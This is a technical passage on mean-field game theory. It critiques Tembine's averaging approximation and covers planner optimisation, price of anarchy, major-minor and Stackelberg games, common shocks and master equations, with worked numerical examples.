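The identity also requires r_g to be the sum of the minor players' payoffs (or their average, if we divide everything by n). Tembine allows the designer to have a different payoff. In that case, the designer can still calculate W_t = r_g + E W_{t+1} by inserting the equilibrium strategies, but W_t is not the sum of the players' values.

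### Replacing the actions with their average

r_g can be hard to calculate when every player does something different, so Tembine replaces each player's action with the average ā. The method comes from *The averaging principle* (Fibich, Gavious and Solan, 2012), which uses it for models whose components have different parameters. The method assumes that r_g has the indistinguishability property and is twice differentiable near the point where everyone chooses ā.

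Let d_j = a_j − ā, and let r̄(x) be the value of r_g when everyone chooses x. A Taylor expansion around (ā, …, ā) gives

r_g(a_1, …, a_n) ≈ r̄(ā) + Σ_j d_j ∂_j r_g + ½ Σ_i Σ_j d_i d_j ∂_i∂_j r_g.

At this point all the players choose the same action, and they are indistinguishable, so the derivative ∂_j r_g is the same for every j. The first-order term is this common derivative times Σ_j d_j, which is zero by the definition of an average.

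For the same reason, there are only two different second derivatives, D = ∂²r_g/∂a_1² and C = ∂²r_g/∂a_1∂a_2. Since the d_j sum to zero, the products d_i d_j with i ≠ j add up to −Σ_j d_j². The second-order term is therefore ½(D − C) Σ_j d_j². Changing everyone's action together shows that r̄″ = nD + n(n−1)C, which lets us eliminate C:

r_g(a_1, …, a_n) − r̄(ā) ≈ n/(2(n−1)) · [D − r̄″(ā)/n²] · Σ_j (a_j − ā)².

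To use this formula, one needs to know r_g only when all players act alike and when a single player departs from the rest.

For example, if r_g = a_1a_2 and the actions are 1 and 0.8, the average action is 0.9, so the approximation is 0.81, whereas the true value is 0.8. Here D = 0, r̄″ = 2 and the squared deviations add up to 0.02, so the formula gives an error of −½·0.02 = −0.01. This matches the actual error exactly because the payoff is quadratic.

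The function r_g must be smooth for the error to be proportional to the square of each player's deviation from the average. If r_g is the larger of the two actions, which is not a smooth function, the true value is 1 and the approximation is 0.9, so the error of 0.1 is as large as each player's deviation.

Fibich and colleagues test the approximation on a queue with eight servers who work at different speeds. An exact solution requires 255 equations, but if every server is treated as working at the average speed, a single formula is enough. With 28 arrivals an hour and an average speed of 5 customers an hour, the formula gives an average of 6.23 customers in the system. In simulations, the error was about 2% when the servers' speeds ranged from 2.75 to 6.75, and below 10% when they ranged from 0.5 to 8.5. The second-order correction, which requires only 16 equations, reduced the error to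 below 1.5%.

This approximation requires similar actions. Unlike the mean-field approximation in the previous section, it does not rely on the law of large numbers, so it does not need many players.

Tembine also gives a simpler bound, in which β is a bound on r̄″:

r_g(a_1, …, a_n) − r̄(ā) ≤ β/(2(n−1)) · (1/n) Σ_j (a_j − ā)².

This bound omits D and is false in general. If it held, the approximation would improve as n grows, even if the actions remained equally spread out. For example, let r_g = Σ_j a_j² with three players, so that r̄(x) = 3x² and β = 6. The true error is Σ_j (a_j − ā)², which is twice the bound. With n players, the error is n − 1 times the bound. The full formula, with D = 2, gives the correct answer.

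Tembine then sets the spread of the actions to n^{−10} and obtains an error of about 1/2²² for two players. The accuracy comes entirely from that choice, but in an actual game the equilibrium determines the spread.

### Extending the approximation over time

Tembine defines ε for a dynamic game as the largest difference between any player's action and the average action, over all dates and histories. Tembine claims that if the transition law is continuous, replacing every action with the average changes the designer's total payoff by O(ε²) for any n ≥ 2. To argue this, Tembine applies the static bound at each date, takes the largest coefficient over all states and adds up the T errors. A shorter conference version, *Nonasymptotic Mean-Field Games*, contains the same claim but not the summation of the players' values.

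However, different actions can also lead to different states. In the longer paper, the bound includes a separate term for the difference in terminal payoffs, and the O(ε²) estimate holds only when both sets of actions lead to the same states.

This gap can remain even when the transitions are continuous. Suppose two players act once and the designer then receives 1 in a good state and 0 in a bad one. Let the probability of the good state be |a_1 − a_2|, which is continuous and symmetric. With actions ā + ε and ā − ε, the designer expects 2ε. If both players choose ā, the designer expects 0, so the error is 2ε, or 0.2 for the actions 1 and 0.8. With the smooth probability (a_1 − a_2)², the error would be 4ε², or 0.04 for the same actions.

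Even with smooth transitions, the approximation can fail when the players are in different states. Suppose r_g = s_1a_1 + s_2a_2, where s_1 = 1 and s_2 = 0. Swapping the two players, including their states, leaves r_g unchanged, but swapping only their actions does not. If a_1 = 1 and a_2 = 0.8, the payoff is 1. Replacing both actions with their average gives 0.9, so the error is again of order ε.

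Both problems disappear if we average whole strategies instead of actions. Let player j in state s choose ā_t(s) + εγ_{j,t}(s), where the γ_{j,t}(s) sum to zero over the players for each t and s. If all players start in the same state, exchanging two players' strategies leaves the expected total unchanged. If that total is also twice differentiable in ε, the first-order terms cancel as before. Fibich and colleagues prove this version of the principle, which uses functions instead of numbers.

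If all players adopt the average of their equilibrium strategies, the result need not be an equilibrium. In the earlier example with ten drivers, five on the bridge and five in the tunnel is an equilibrium, and each driver needs 20 minutes. The average strategy is to take the bridge with probability 1/2. If everyone did this, a driver would expect to spend 21 minutes on the bridge and would do better to take the tunnel. The expected total travel time would rise from 200 minutes to 205. The second-order formula gives this 5-minute increase exactly, but the designer would be evaluating behaviour that the drivers would not keep up.

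### A repeated auction

Tembine's main dynamic example is a series of first-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the bid. At each date, a bidder learns the value v of the object for sale and then chooses a bid b. The bidder's state is the remaining budget s, which falls by c(s,b) after a win. If P_t(b) is the probability that b beats the other bids, the recursion is

V_t(s) = E_v sup_b { P_t(b)[v − b + V_{t+1}(s − c(s,b))] + (1 − P_t(b)) V_{t+1}(s) }.

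The supremum is inside the expectation because the bidder sees v before bidding. Winning rather than losing earns the bidder v − b but lowers the future value from V_{t+1}(s) to V_{t+1}(s − c(s,b)). The bidder therefore counts this drop as part of the price, and bids cautiously if the money is likely to be worth more later.

The designer here is the seller, whose payoff is the revenue, so adding up the bidders' expected payoffs gives the wrong figure for the designer. For example, in a single auction with three bidders whose valuations are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, each bids two-thirds of their valuation in equilibrium. The highest valuation is 3/4 on average, so the seller's expected revenue is 1/2, while the bidders' expected payoffs add up to 1/4.

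If the bidders' values follow different distributions, Tembine replaces each distribution function F_{j,t} with the average over the bidders and claims that this changes the seller's total revenue by only O(ε²), where ε is now the largest difference between any bidder's distribution function and the average. Unlike averaging actions, this method recalculates the bids for the average distribution, so both revenues come from equilibria.

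For a single first-price auction, the approximation is well supported. Fibich and colleagues cite a proof by Lebrun that revenue is differentiable in ε, and numerical results in which the error was typically below 1%, even for ε = 0.4. In the repeated auction, revenue also depends on how budgets and future bids respond to the distributions. Tembine extends the static result to all dates without proving that this dependence is smooth, and budget limits may well create kinks in it. The bidders' distributions are also interchangeable only if bidders start with equal budgets.

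### Equilibrium and the planner's optimum

In the continuum version of the two-place game with 80% of the players starting in A, the equilibrium value is −1.9 for players in A and −1.1 for players in B. The average is therefore 0.8·(−1.9) + 0.2·(−1.1) = −1.74.

Now suppose a planner can tell everyone what to do. If the planner moves players from A to B only at time 0, so that a share x remains in A, the average payoff is

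−0.68 − 0.2(0.8 − x) − 2[x² + (1−x)²].

The first term is the congestion at time 0, the second is the cost of moving and the third is the congestion in the two later periods. The derivative is 4.2 − 8x, so the best share is 0.525 and the highest average is −1.7375. (Moving players later would not help, because it costs the same and relieves congestion for only one period.)

| | Equilibrium | Planner's optimum |
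|---|---|---|
| Share in A at times 1 and 2 | 0.55 | 0.525 |
| Average payoff | −1.74 | −1.7375 |
| Payoff of a player who stays in A | −1.9 | −1.85 |
| Payoff of a player who leaves A | −1.9 | −1.95 |
| Payoff of a player who starts in B | −1.1 | −1.15 |

The planner's optimum is not an equilibrium. Players who leave A get 0.1 less than those who stay, so each of them would rather have stayed. The optimum also doesn't benefit everyone, since the players who start in B lose 0.05.

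The two outcomes differ because a player who stays in A also makes A worse for everyone else there. One player among n lowers each of the others' payoffs by 1/n, but about nx others are affected, so the total harm is about x per period, however large n is. A planner therefore has to count a player's effect on the aggregate even in a large population, where the individual can ignore it.

A toll can make players take this harm into account. If each player pays an amount equal to the share of players in the same place, the payoff per period before moving costs falls from −m(s) to −2m(s). Players in A are then indifferent when 4(2x − 1) = 0.2, which gives x = 0.525. If the authority divides the revenue equally among all players, the average payoff is −1.7375. *Connections between Mean-Field Game and Social Welfare Optimization* (2017) describes a similar approach, in which a coordinator designs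 a game whose equilibrium approaches the social optimum as the population grows.

A designer who can only decide whether to propose the game cannot add tolls. If the average payoff without the game is −1.739, this designer should not propose it, even though the same game with tolls would be worthwhile.

### Mean-field control

The planner's problem for a continuum of players is called mean-field control. In the earlier notation, where J(π;m) is the payoff from strategy π against the path m and m^π is the path that π generates, the two problems are

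- mean-field game: J(π;m^π) ≥ J(π′;m^π) for every π′,
- mean-field control: J(π;m^π) ≥ J(π′;m^{π′}) for every π′.

In the game, one player considers switching to π′ while the path stays the same, whereas in the control problem everyone switches, so the path changes too. Carmona, Delarue and Lachapelle (2012), in *Control of McKean-Vlasov Dynamics versus Mean Field Games*, describe this as a difference in the order of two steps and show that the order affects the solution. In a mean-field game, one first optimises against a fixed path and then matches the path to the result, while in mean-field control one first matches the path to each strategy and then optimises.

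The control problem has a Bellman recursion of its own. Its state is the distribution m, and the planner's action is the rule π(a|s) that everyone will follow:

W_t(m) = sup_π [ Σ_s Σ_a m(s) π(a|s) r(s,a,m) + W_{t+1}(m′) ], with W_T(m) = Σ_s m(s) g(s,m),

where m′ is the next distribution when everyone follows π. By contrast, averaging the values in the master equation, U_t(m) = Σ_s m(s)V_t(s,m), gives

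U_t(m) = Σ_s Σ_a m(s) π(a|s) r(s,a,m) + U_{t+1}(m′),

where π is the equilibrium rule. This is the continuum version of Tembine's sum. The only difference between the two recursions is the supremum, so U_t(m) can never exceed W_t(m).

*Mean Field Markov Decision Processes* (2021) studies the planner's recursion in discrete time. Without common noise, the problem is deterministic. Standard methods such as value iteration apply, and an optimal policy for the continuum is nearly optimal for a large finite population. Unlike the master equation, the recursion doesn't require a fixed point at each m, because the planner's choice of π determines m′. The optimal value is unique even if several plans attain it.

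Mean-field control usually assumes that everyone uses the same rule. *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games beyond Perfect Homogeneity* (2025) distinguishes this from a social optimum, which is the best combination of strategies when players may be treated differently. In the two-place game with a continuum of players, requiring a common rule makes no difference, because a common probability of moving can send any fraction of the players from A to B. With two players who start together, the best total is −2.2 if the planner can tell one to move and the other to stay. If both must use the same probabilities, the best total is about −3.79, hardly better than the −3.8 of the symmetric equilibrium.

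### The planner's problem from one player's point of view

The function W_t(m) does not tell an individual what to expect. Huang, Sheu and Sun (2024), in *Mean Field Social Optimization*, therefore keep a value V(t,s,m) for each player but change what the player maximises. In discrete time, and with an aggregate that consists only of states, their idea is that player i chooses the action that maximises

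r(s_i,a,m) + E Σ_k V_{k,t+1},

where the sum runs over all players. Here the players' values are added up before the maximisation, whereas Tembine adds them up afterwards. The player thus takes into account the small effect of the action on each of the others.

The resulting rule is "person-by-person" optimal, meaning that no player can raise the group's total by changing strategy alone. Every social optimum has this property, but so do some poor outcomes. In the game where everyone receives the product of all efforts, the social optimum is full effort by everyone. Zero effort by everyone is also person-by-person optimal, because one person's effort cannot make the product positive. Huang and colleagues prove that, in their continuous-time model, a player who deviates from their rule can improve the group's total by at most order 1/n if the equation for V has a sufficiently regular solution.

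One can also find the planner's solution by adding a term to an ordinary one-player recursion. If the transition law does not depend on m, the additional payoff from being in state s is

Σ_y Σ_b m(y) π(b|y) ∂r(y,b,m)/∂m(s),

which measures how one more player in s affects everyone else. In the two-place game it equals −m(s), the negative of the toll. *Neural Parameter Calibration for Finite-State Mean Field Games* (2026) includes a derivative term of this kind in a continuous-time model with a penalty for crowding. In its simulations, the planner moved players out of a crowded starting state faster than selfish players left it.

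### How much does equilibrium lose?

The usual measure is the price of anarchy, which *Price of Anarchy for Mean Field Games* (2018) defines as the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest cost a planner can achieve. For the two-place game it is 1.74/1.7375, or about 1.001, so a planner could reduce losses by only about 0.1%.

The ratio can be much larger. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives Pigou's example of two roads. One always costs 1, and the other costs the fraction of drivers who use it. In equilibrium everyone takes the second road, at a cost of 1. A planner would send half of the drivers down each, for an average cost of 0.75, so the price of anarchy is 4/3. In a verification example in *Extended Mean Field Control Games with Moment Interactions* (2026), the loss was about 8%. A parameter in that model varies it from a pure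 game to pure control, and the loss disappears at the control end.

When a game has several equilibria, the worst one may be far from optimal even if another is efficient. In the synchronisation game with h = 2 and an even start, the average payoff is −0.125 if everyone gathers in one state and −0.5 if nobody switches. A planner cannot do better than −0.125, so two of the three equilibria are efficient. The price of anarchy is still 4, because it is calculated from the worst equilibrium.

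*On the (in)efficiency of MFG equilibria* (2018) derives equalities that every efficient equilibrium must satisfy. In the two-place game, the corresponding requirement is that one more player would do the others the same total harm in either place at times 1 and 2. A share of 0.55 does not meet this requirement, because the harm per period is 0.55 in A and 0.45 in B. A game can have a potential and still have an inefficient equilibrium. The equilibrium of this game maximises a potential that counts only half of congestion's effect on the average payoff.

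Competitive markets are an important exception to Garrido-Merchán's claim that equilibrium and the planner's optimum coincide only in degenerate cases. *Propagation of carbon price shocks through the value chain* (2025) models firms that respond to market prices and may default, and finds that their equilibrium also maximises the economy's total surplus.

Whether an equilibrium is efficient also depends on whose payoffs the planner counts. In the Cournot model with price 1 − ā and no costs, a continuum of firms produces ā = 1 and earns nothing. A planner who adds up only the firms' payoffs would choose ā = 1/2, which earns them 1/4 on average. If the planner includes the consumers' gains, the total is ā − ā²/2, which is highest at the equilibrium output of 1.

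## What happens to the minor players' strategies when a major player or a common shock moves the aggregate?

An accident that blocks a road affects every driver on it at once. Unlike independent shocks, it does not average out, so the aggregate stays random no matter how many drivers there are. A major player whose state or actions are random has the same effect. *Learning Discrete-Time Major-Minor Mean Field Games* (Cui, Dayanıklı and colleagues, 2023) treats such common noise as a major player without actions, so the same equations cover both cases.

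### An accident in the two-place game

Suppose the two-place game has T = 2, a moving cost of 0.2 and 80% of the players starting in A. Just before the players choose at time 1, an accident happens in B with probability 1/2. Everyone sees whether it happens, and if it does, anyone who ends the game in B loses a further 0.6.

Without an accident, the last decision works as before, and nobody moves if the share in A is between 0.4 and 0.6. After an accident, a player in B gains by moving if the final share y in A will satisfy 0.2 + y < (1 − y) + 0.6, i.e. if y is below 0.7. At time 0, each player in A leaves with probability 1/4, which brings the share in A to 0.6. The rest depends on the accident:

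| Event | Who moves at time 1 | Final share in A | Value in A at time 1 | Value in B at time 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No accident | Nobody | 0.6 | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Accident | 25% of B | 0.7 | −1.3 | −1.3 |

The average values are −1.25 in A and −1.05 in B. A player who leaves A at time 0 therefore gains 0.2 on average, which equals the cost of moving, so players in A are indifferent between staying and leaving.

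The final share in A is random even though the population is infinite. At time 1 the share is 0.6 in both cases, so a player who knows only the date, their own state and the distribution cannot tell what to do. The value must also depend on whether the accident has happened. In a longer game, the latest shock alone is not enough either, because the same accident can happen when the players are distributed differently.

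The value can reflect changes in the aggregate in two ways. It can take the current distribution m as an argument, as in the master equation, or it can depend on the history of shocks, which determines m once the minor players' strategy is known.

### The two recursions

Let s⁰ and a⁰ be the major player's state and action, and write r⁰, g⁰, q⁰, π⁰ and V⁰ for the major player's payoffs, transition law, strategy and value. The major player observes s⁰ and m, and a minor player also observes the own state s. If the minor players use π and the major player takes action a⁰, the next distribution is

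m′(s′) = Σ_y Σ_b m(y) π_t(b|y,s⁰,m) q(s′|y,b,s⁰,a⁰,m).

There is nothing random in m′ once s⁰, a⁰ and m are known. The path of m is random only because a⁰ and the major player's next state can be. A minor player's recursion is

V_t(s,s⁰,m) = sup_a E[ r(s,a,s⁰,a⁰,m) + Σ_{s′} q(s′|s,a,s⁰,a⁰,m) V_{t+1}(s′,s⁰′,m′) ],

where E averages over the major player's action a⁰ and next state s⁰′. The major player's recursion is

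V⁰_t(s⁰,m) = sup_{a⁰} [ r⁰(s⁰,a⁰,m) + Σ_{s⁰′} q⁰(s⁰′|s⁰,a⁰,m) V⁰_{t+1}(s⁰′,m′) ].

At time T the values are g(s,s⁰,m) and g⁰(s⁰,m). In a Nash equilibrium among all players, π attains the supremum in the minor player's recursion and π⁰ attains it in the major player's. With a common shock and no major player, the major player's recursion is not needed and E averages over the shock alone.

The distribution m′ depends on a⁰ but not on a. A minor player therefore takes m′ as given, while the major player accounts for how its action changes m′ when optimizing. Even if a⁰ has no direct effect on the minor players' transitions, it can change s⁰′, and they react to that change at the next date.

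For this reason, one cannot define the major player's best response by fixing a path of the aggregate, the way one does in an ordinary mean-field game. *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games beyond Perfect Homogeneity* instead defines the major player's payoff as a function of the minor players' strategy. When the major player deviates, that strategy stays the same, but the distribution may change.

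Carmona and Wang (2018), in *Finite State Mean Field Games with Major and Minor Players*, make the same distinction in continuous time. The major player solves a control problem whose state includes the distribution, much like the planner in the previous section. Each minor player solves an ordinary Markov decision problem. An equilibrium is a fixed point of the two best responses. Carmona and Wang prove that one exists under suitable assumptions, and that it gives an approximate Nash equilibrium when there are finitely many minor players. In several earlier models, the major player's state affected the minor players' costs but not their movements.

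### Nash equilibrium and leadership

A road authority may be able to announce a toll and commit to it. In a leadership, or Stackelberg, equilibrium, such a major player commits first, and the minor players then reach an equilibrium among themselves. The major player compares the equilibria that would follow different commitments, whereas in a Nash equilibrium it takes the minor players' strategy as given.

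To see the difference, take the one-decision game with 80% of the players in A and a moving cost of 0.2. An authority chooses a toll τ between 0 and 1, which everyone who ends in A must pay, and its payoff is the revenue. If a share x ends in A, a player there is indifferent between staying and leaving when

x + τ = 0.2 + (1 − x), or x = 0.6 − τ/2.

If the authority and the players choose at the same time, the authority charges 1, because a higher toll raises more revenue for any fixed x above zero. The players expect this, so only 10% of the population ends in A. If the authority can commit to a toll beforehand, it maximises τ(0.6 − τ/2) and charges 0.6.

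| | Nash equilibrium | Leadership |
|---|---|---|
| Toll | 1 | 0.6 |
| Probability that a player leaves A | 0.875 | 0.625 |
| Final share in A | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Revenue | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Value of a player who starts in A | −1.9 | −1.7 |
| Value of a player who starts in B | −1.1 | −0.9 |

Here commitment helps everyone. The minor players avoid the maximum toll, and the authority collects more because fewer of them leave.

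The Nash result depends on the players choosing before they see the toll. Suppose instead that the authority posts the toll one period before they move, so the toll is part of s⁰ when they choose. If their strategy is optimal at every toll, the authority's value after posting τ is τ(0.6 − τ/2), which it maximizes by choosing τ = 0.6. The Nash equilibrium given by the two recursions then has the same toll as the leadership solution, without commitment.

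The equilibrium can also depend on what information the players' strategies use. A closed-loop strategy reacts to the current states, while an open-loop strategy depends only on the random noise. *An Overview of Some Extensions* notes that the two usually lead to the same equilibria in standard mean-field games, but that the choice between them matters when there is a major player. The posted-toll game has no noise, so an open-loop strategy cannot react to a different toll, and the authority again charges 1 even though everyone can see the toll.

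If the minor players have several equilibria, a leader must also predict which one they will choose. *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games beyond Perfect Homogeneity* distinguishes an optimistic leader, who expects the equilibrium best for the leader, from a pessimistic one, who expects the worst. In the synchronisation game with h = 2 and an even start, the final share in state 1 can be 0, 1/2 or 1. Suppose a café owner can open in state 1 at a cost of 0.3 and will earn revenue equal to this share. An optimistic owner expects a profit of 0.7 and opens, while a pessimistic one expects a loss of 0.3 and does not.

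An optimistic leader can always do at least as well as in a Nash equilibrium by committing to its strategy from that equilibrium. A pessimistic leader has no such guarantee, because the minor players might respond to the same strategy with a different equilibrium.

### A recursion for leaders

Vasal and Berry (2022), in *Master Equation for Discrete-Time Stackelberg Mean Field Games with single leader*, extend Vasal's backward algorithm to leadership. If the leader has no private state, each date requires two steps for every distribution m:

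- For each possible choice of the leader, find a fixed point for the minor players, as in the original algorithm.
- Let the leader select the choice with the highest payoff today plus discounted value tomorrow, taking the minor players' response into account.

The leader may also have a private state. The minor players then hold a common belief about it, which they update from the leader's actions, and both value functions also take this belief as an argument.

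Vasal and Berry prove that any solution of the recursion is a Stackelberg equilibrium in their sense, and that the recursion can find every such equilibrium. They leave existence conditions to future work. When the minor players have several equilibria at some date, the leader's maximisation also needs a selection rule, such as the optimistic one.

In their definition, the leader moves first at each date, and its policy must be optimal from every date onward. This excludes promises that the leader would later want to break. Suppose the players in the toll game choose at time 0 and the authority sets the toll at time 1. If the authority could commit at time 0, it would promise a toll of 0.6. But after the players have chosen, a toll of 1 raises more revenue, so the recursion gives a toll of 1 and a share of only 0.1 in A.

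Vasal and Berry's formula for the next distribution is also less general than it appears, because it averages over the leader's random action even though all the minor players face the same realised action. If an authority tosses a coin and then moves everyone to A or everyone to B, the next share in A is 1 or 0, but the formula gives 1/2. The problem does not arise if the leader plays a pure strategy and has no private state.

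One of their numerical examples models infection. A healthy player becomes infected with probability 0.9 times the infected share, and the leader sets the price of a treatment, weighing the population's welfare against the cost of subsidies. The population converges to a state in which everyone is healthy. Unlike in Vasal's earlier example, this state sustains itself, because the risk of infection is zero when nobody is infected.

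In the other example, a firm sets the price of its product while a competitor's price stays fixed. Buyers like popular products, and their tastes tend to persist if they buy what they already prefer. The firm benefits from offering incentives only until the distribution of tastes settles.

Vasal (2022), in *Master equation of discrete-time Stackelberg mean field games with multiple leaders*, combines the two solution concepts. Several leaders commit to policies that are in Nash equilibrium with one another. Several major followers and a continuum of minor followers then respond, also in Nash equilibrium. The model could describe a government that commits to regulations, a few large firms that do not commit, and their many customers.

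*An Extension of Major-Minor Mean Field Game Theory* (Muñoz González, 2026) builds on a continuous-time formulation by Bensoussan, Chau and Yam, which solves three nested problems: a minor player's best response, the equilibrium among the minor players, and the dominating player's choice. Carmona and Wang observe that the original formulation seems to describe a Stackelberg game, since only the minor players end up in Nash equilibrium. Muñoz González lets payoffs depend on the joint distribution of states and actions, as a Cournot model requires, lets the dominating player's actions affect the minor players directly, and derives necessary conditions for optimality.

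### Computing a Nash equilibrium

Cui and colleagues study the Nash version in discrete time, with finitely many states and actions. They first connect it to a game with one major player and n minor players. They assume that the transition laws, payoffs and permitted strategies are all Lipschitz, so a change in the distribution changes each of them by at most a fixed multiple of the size of that change. An equilibrium of the limiting game is then an ε-equilibrium of the finite game for both the major and minor players, with ε of order 1/√n.

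Cui and colleagues use a different proof from the one for a deterministic aggregate, because the empirical distribution no longer approaches a known path. They show that the joint probabilities of states, actions and distributions approach those in the limiting game, but leave open whether an exact equilibrium exists when strategies depend on a random distribution.

The search for an equilibrium uses fictitious play, with separate averages for the major player and the minor players. Plain repeated best response usually cycled in the reported experiments.

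For a continuous-time version of fictitious play, they prove that the sum of the two exploitabilities falls at least as fast as 1/τ, where τ is the running time of the algorithm. The theorem needs strong assumptions:

- Transitions do not depend on the minor players' distribution.
- The effects of actions and of the distribution on payoffs are additively separable.
- The minor players' payoffs satisfy Lasry–Lions monotonicity, and the major player's payoff satisfies a related condition along the path of the algorithm.
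- Switching the major player to a best response does not increase what a minor player gains from their own previous best response.

Cui and colleagues give simple cases in which the conditions on the major player hold. The related monotonicity condition holds if the distribution does not affect the major player's payoff, and the last condition holds if the major player does not affect the minor players. Each case removes one direction of influence, so they provide little evidence about whether the conditions hold in games where both sides affect each other strongly.

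The practical algorithm divides the set of distributions into small cells and represents each cell by one distribution. For a given major state and action, each cell leads to exactly one next cell, so the Bellman recursions become finite tables. If distributions in the same cell are at most δ apart, the errors in the values and exploitabilities are of order δ. This bound again assumes Lipschitz strategies, but the computed strategies are constant within cells and can jump at the boundaries.

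The method was tested on three problems:

| Problem | What minor players decide | What the major player does |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | Whether to take costly precautions | A government encourages precautions as seasons of low and high infectivity alternate at random |
| Buffet | Which buffet to visit, preferring full and uncrowded ones | A caterer refills the buffets and tries to keep them equally full |
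| Advertising | Whether to switch between two subscription services | A regulator sets the price of advertising and tries to prevent a monopoly |

Fictitious play reduced both exploitabilities in all three problems. The decline was smoothest for the buffet problem, which satisfies all the convergence conditions except the last. The results changed little once the grid was fine enough, and the final experiments used 120 intervals per dimension. When Cui and colleagues simulated finite populations, the average payoffs quickly approached the predicted ones as the number of players grew, although the strategies were not Lipschitz.

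In the epidemic, minor players take precautions only when the infected share is above a threshold. The government encourages precautions in the season of low infectivity. In the other season, the high risk of infection already makes people careful. Infections rise toward the end of the game because players ignore illness after the horizon.

The method finds only one equilibrium when there are several, and the number of cells grows quickly with the number of minor states. *An Overview of Some Extensions*, from November 2025, lists this algorithm for discrete time and finite states, but identifies no method for general major-minor games in continuous time and space. It also identifies very few numerical methods for leadership.

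### Shocks at random times

Neumann and Seifried (2024), in *Finite State Mean Field Games with Common Shocks*, use the history of shocks instead of a grid of distributions. In their continuous-time model, a shock such as a natural disaster or a policy change arrives at a random time. It can alter payoffs and transition rates and instantly move players from one state to another.

Let u be the list of times at which shocks have occurred. In equilibrium, the distribution is a function μ(t,u) of the date and this list. If shocks arrive at rate λ and a shock moves a player from s to J(s), the value satisfies

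−∂V/∂t(t,s,u) = max_a [ r + Σ_{s′≠s} q(s′|s,a) (V(t,s′,u) − V(t,s,u)) ] + λ [ V(t,J(s),u⁺) − V(t,s,u) ].

Here q gives transition rates, and u⁺ is the list u with the current time t added. The payoffs and rates may also depend on μ(t,u) and the number of past shocks. The last term is the expected change in value from the next shock. It affects the value today, so players prepare for a shock before it happens.

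If at most n shocks can occur, the last term vanishes after the nth. For given distributions, one can therefore solve the equation for histories with n shocks, then for those with n − 1, and so on. The distributions have to be calculated in the opposite order, starting with no shocks, because the starting distribution after each shock comes from the history before it. Neumann and Seifried prove that this coupled system has exactly one solution on a short horizon and that a fixed-point iteration finds it.

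With 50 possible dates and at most three shocks, there are 20,876 histories. If a shock could happen at every date, there would be about 10^15. Limiting the number of shocks therefore leaves far fewer histories to compute, and it adds little error when many shocks are unlikely. If shocks arrive at a constant rate and one is expected over the whole game, the chance of more than three is about 1.9%, and the chance of more than five is about 0.06%. Neumann and Seifried prove that an equilibrium for at most n shocks is an ε-equilibrium of the game with unlimited shocks, with ε = Lc^n for some L > 0 and c between 0 and 1. They illustrate the method with a model of corruption in which random audits are the common shocks.

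### What stays fixed when the major player deviates?

Mou, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *Local Well-posedness of General Mean Field Game Master Equations*, define a Nash equilibrium differently, by holding fixed a map from every path of the major player's state to a path of distributions. If the major player deviates, its state follows a different path, and the map gives the corresponding distributions. This reflects the fact that minor players can observe the major player's state but need not observe the noise behind it.

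The map only has to be correct for paths that can occur in equilibrium. If the major player's state is noisy enough, every path that a deviation could cause can also occur without one. The map is then correct after deviations too, and the definition gives the same result as holding the minor players' strategy fixed.

Without noise, the map could contain an empty threat. In the posted-toll game, suppose the map has half of the population ending in A if the toll is 0.2 and nobody ending there at any other toll. The authority would then charge 0.2. But the threat is empty, because if nobody ended in A at a toll of 0.3, a player in A would do better to stay. Mou and colleagues exclude this example by assuming non-degenerate noise in the major player's state and requiring the map to change gradually with the path. The two recursions also exclude it, because they require minor players to act optimally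 at every toll.

### When do the coupled equations have a solution?

In continuous time, the two recursions become a pair of master equations, one for V(t,s,s⁰,m) and one for V⁰(t,s⁰,m). Cardaliaguet, Cirant and Porretta had already solved them for short horizons when the intensity of the noise is constant. Mou and colleagues allow more general noise, including cases where the minor players have little or no noise of their own. They first solve an auxiliary game in which the distribution depends on the major player's noise instead of the major player's state. Both games have the same master equations, so they can use the solution to construct an equilibrium of the original game.

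Long horizons need further conditions, and *Lipschitz Solutions to Mean Field Games with a Major Player and Applications* (Meynard, 2026) compares two sets of them. Delarue and Mou assume Lasry–Lions monotonicity for the minor players and enough noise in the major player's state. The amount of noise needed generally depends on the horizon, but they remove this dependence by assuming that the link between the major and minor players weakens over time.

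Meynard also needs enough noise but replaces the weakening link with a joint monotonicity condition on the major and minor players. This condition restricts payoffs and dynamics more strongly, but under some additional assumptions, one level of noise suffices for every horizon, even if the two sides continue to affect each other strongly.

Meynard's solutions need only be Lipschitz, so they may not be differentiable in the distribution. For given data there is at most one such solution, and it corresponds to a Nash equilibrium. The paper also gives an algorithm that repeatedly solves decoupled forward and backward equations, and proves that the algorithm's error shrinks exponentially under the joint monotonicity condition.
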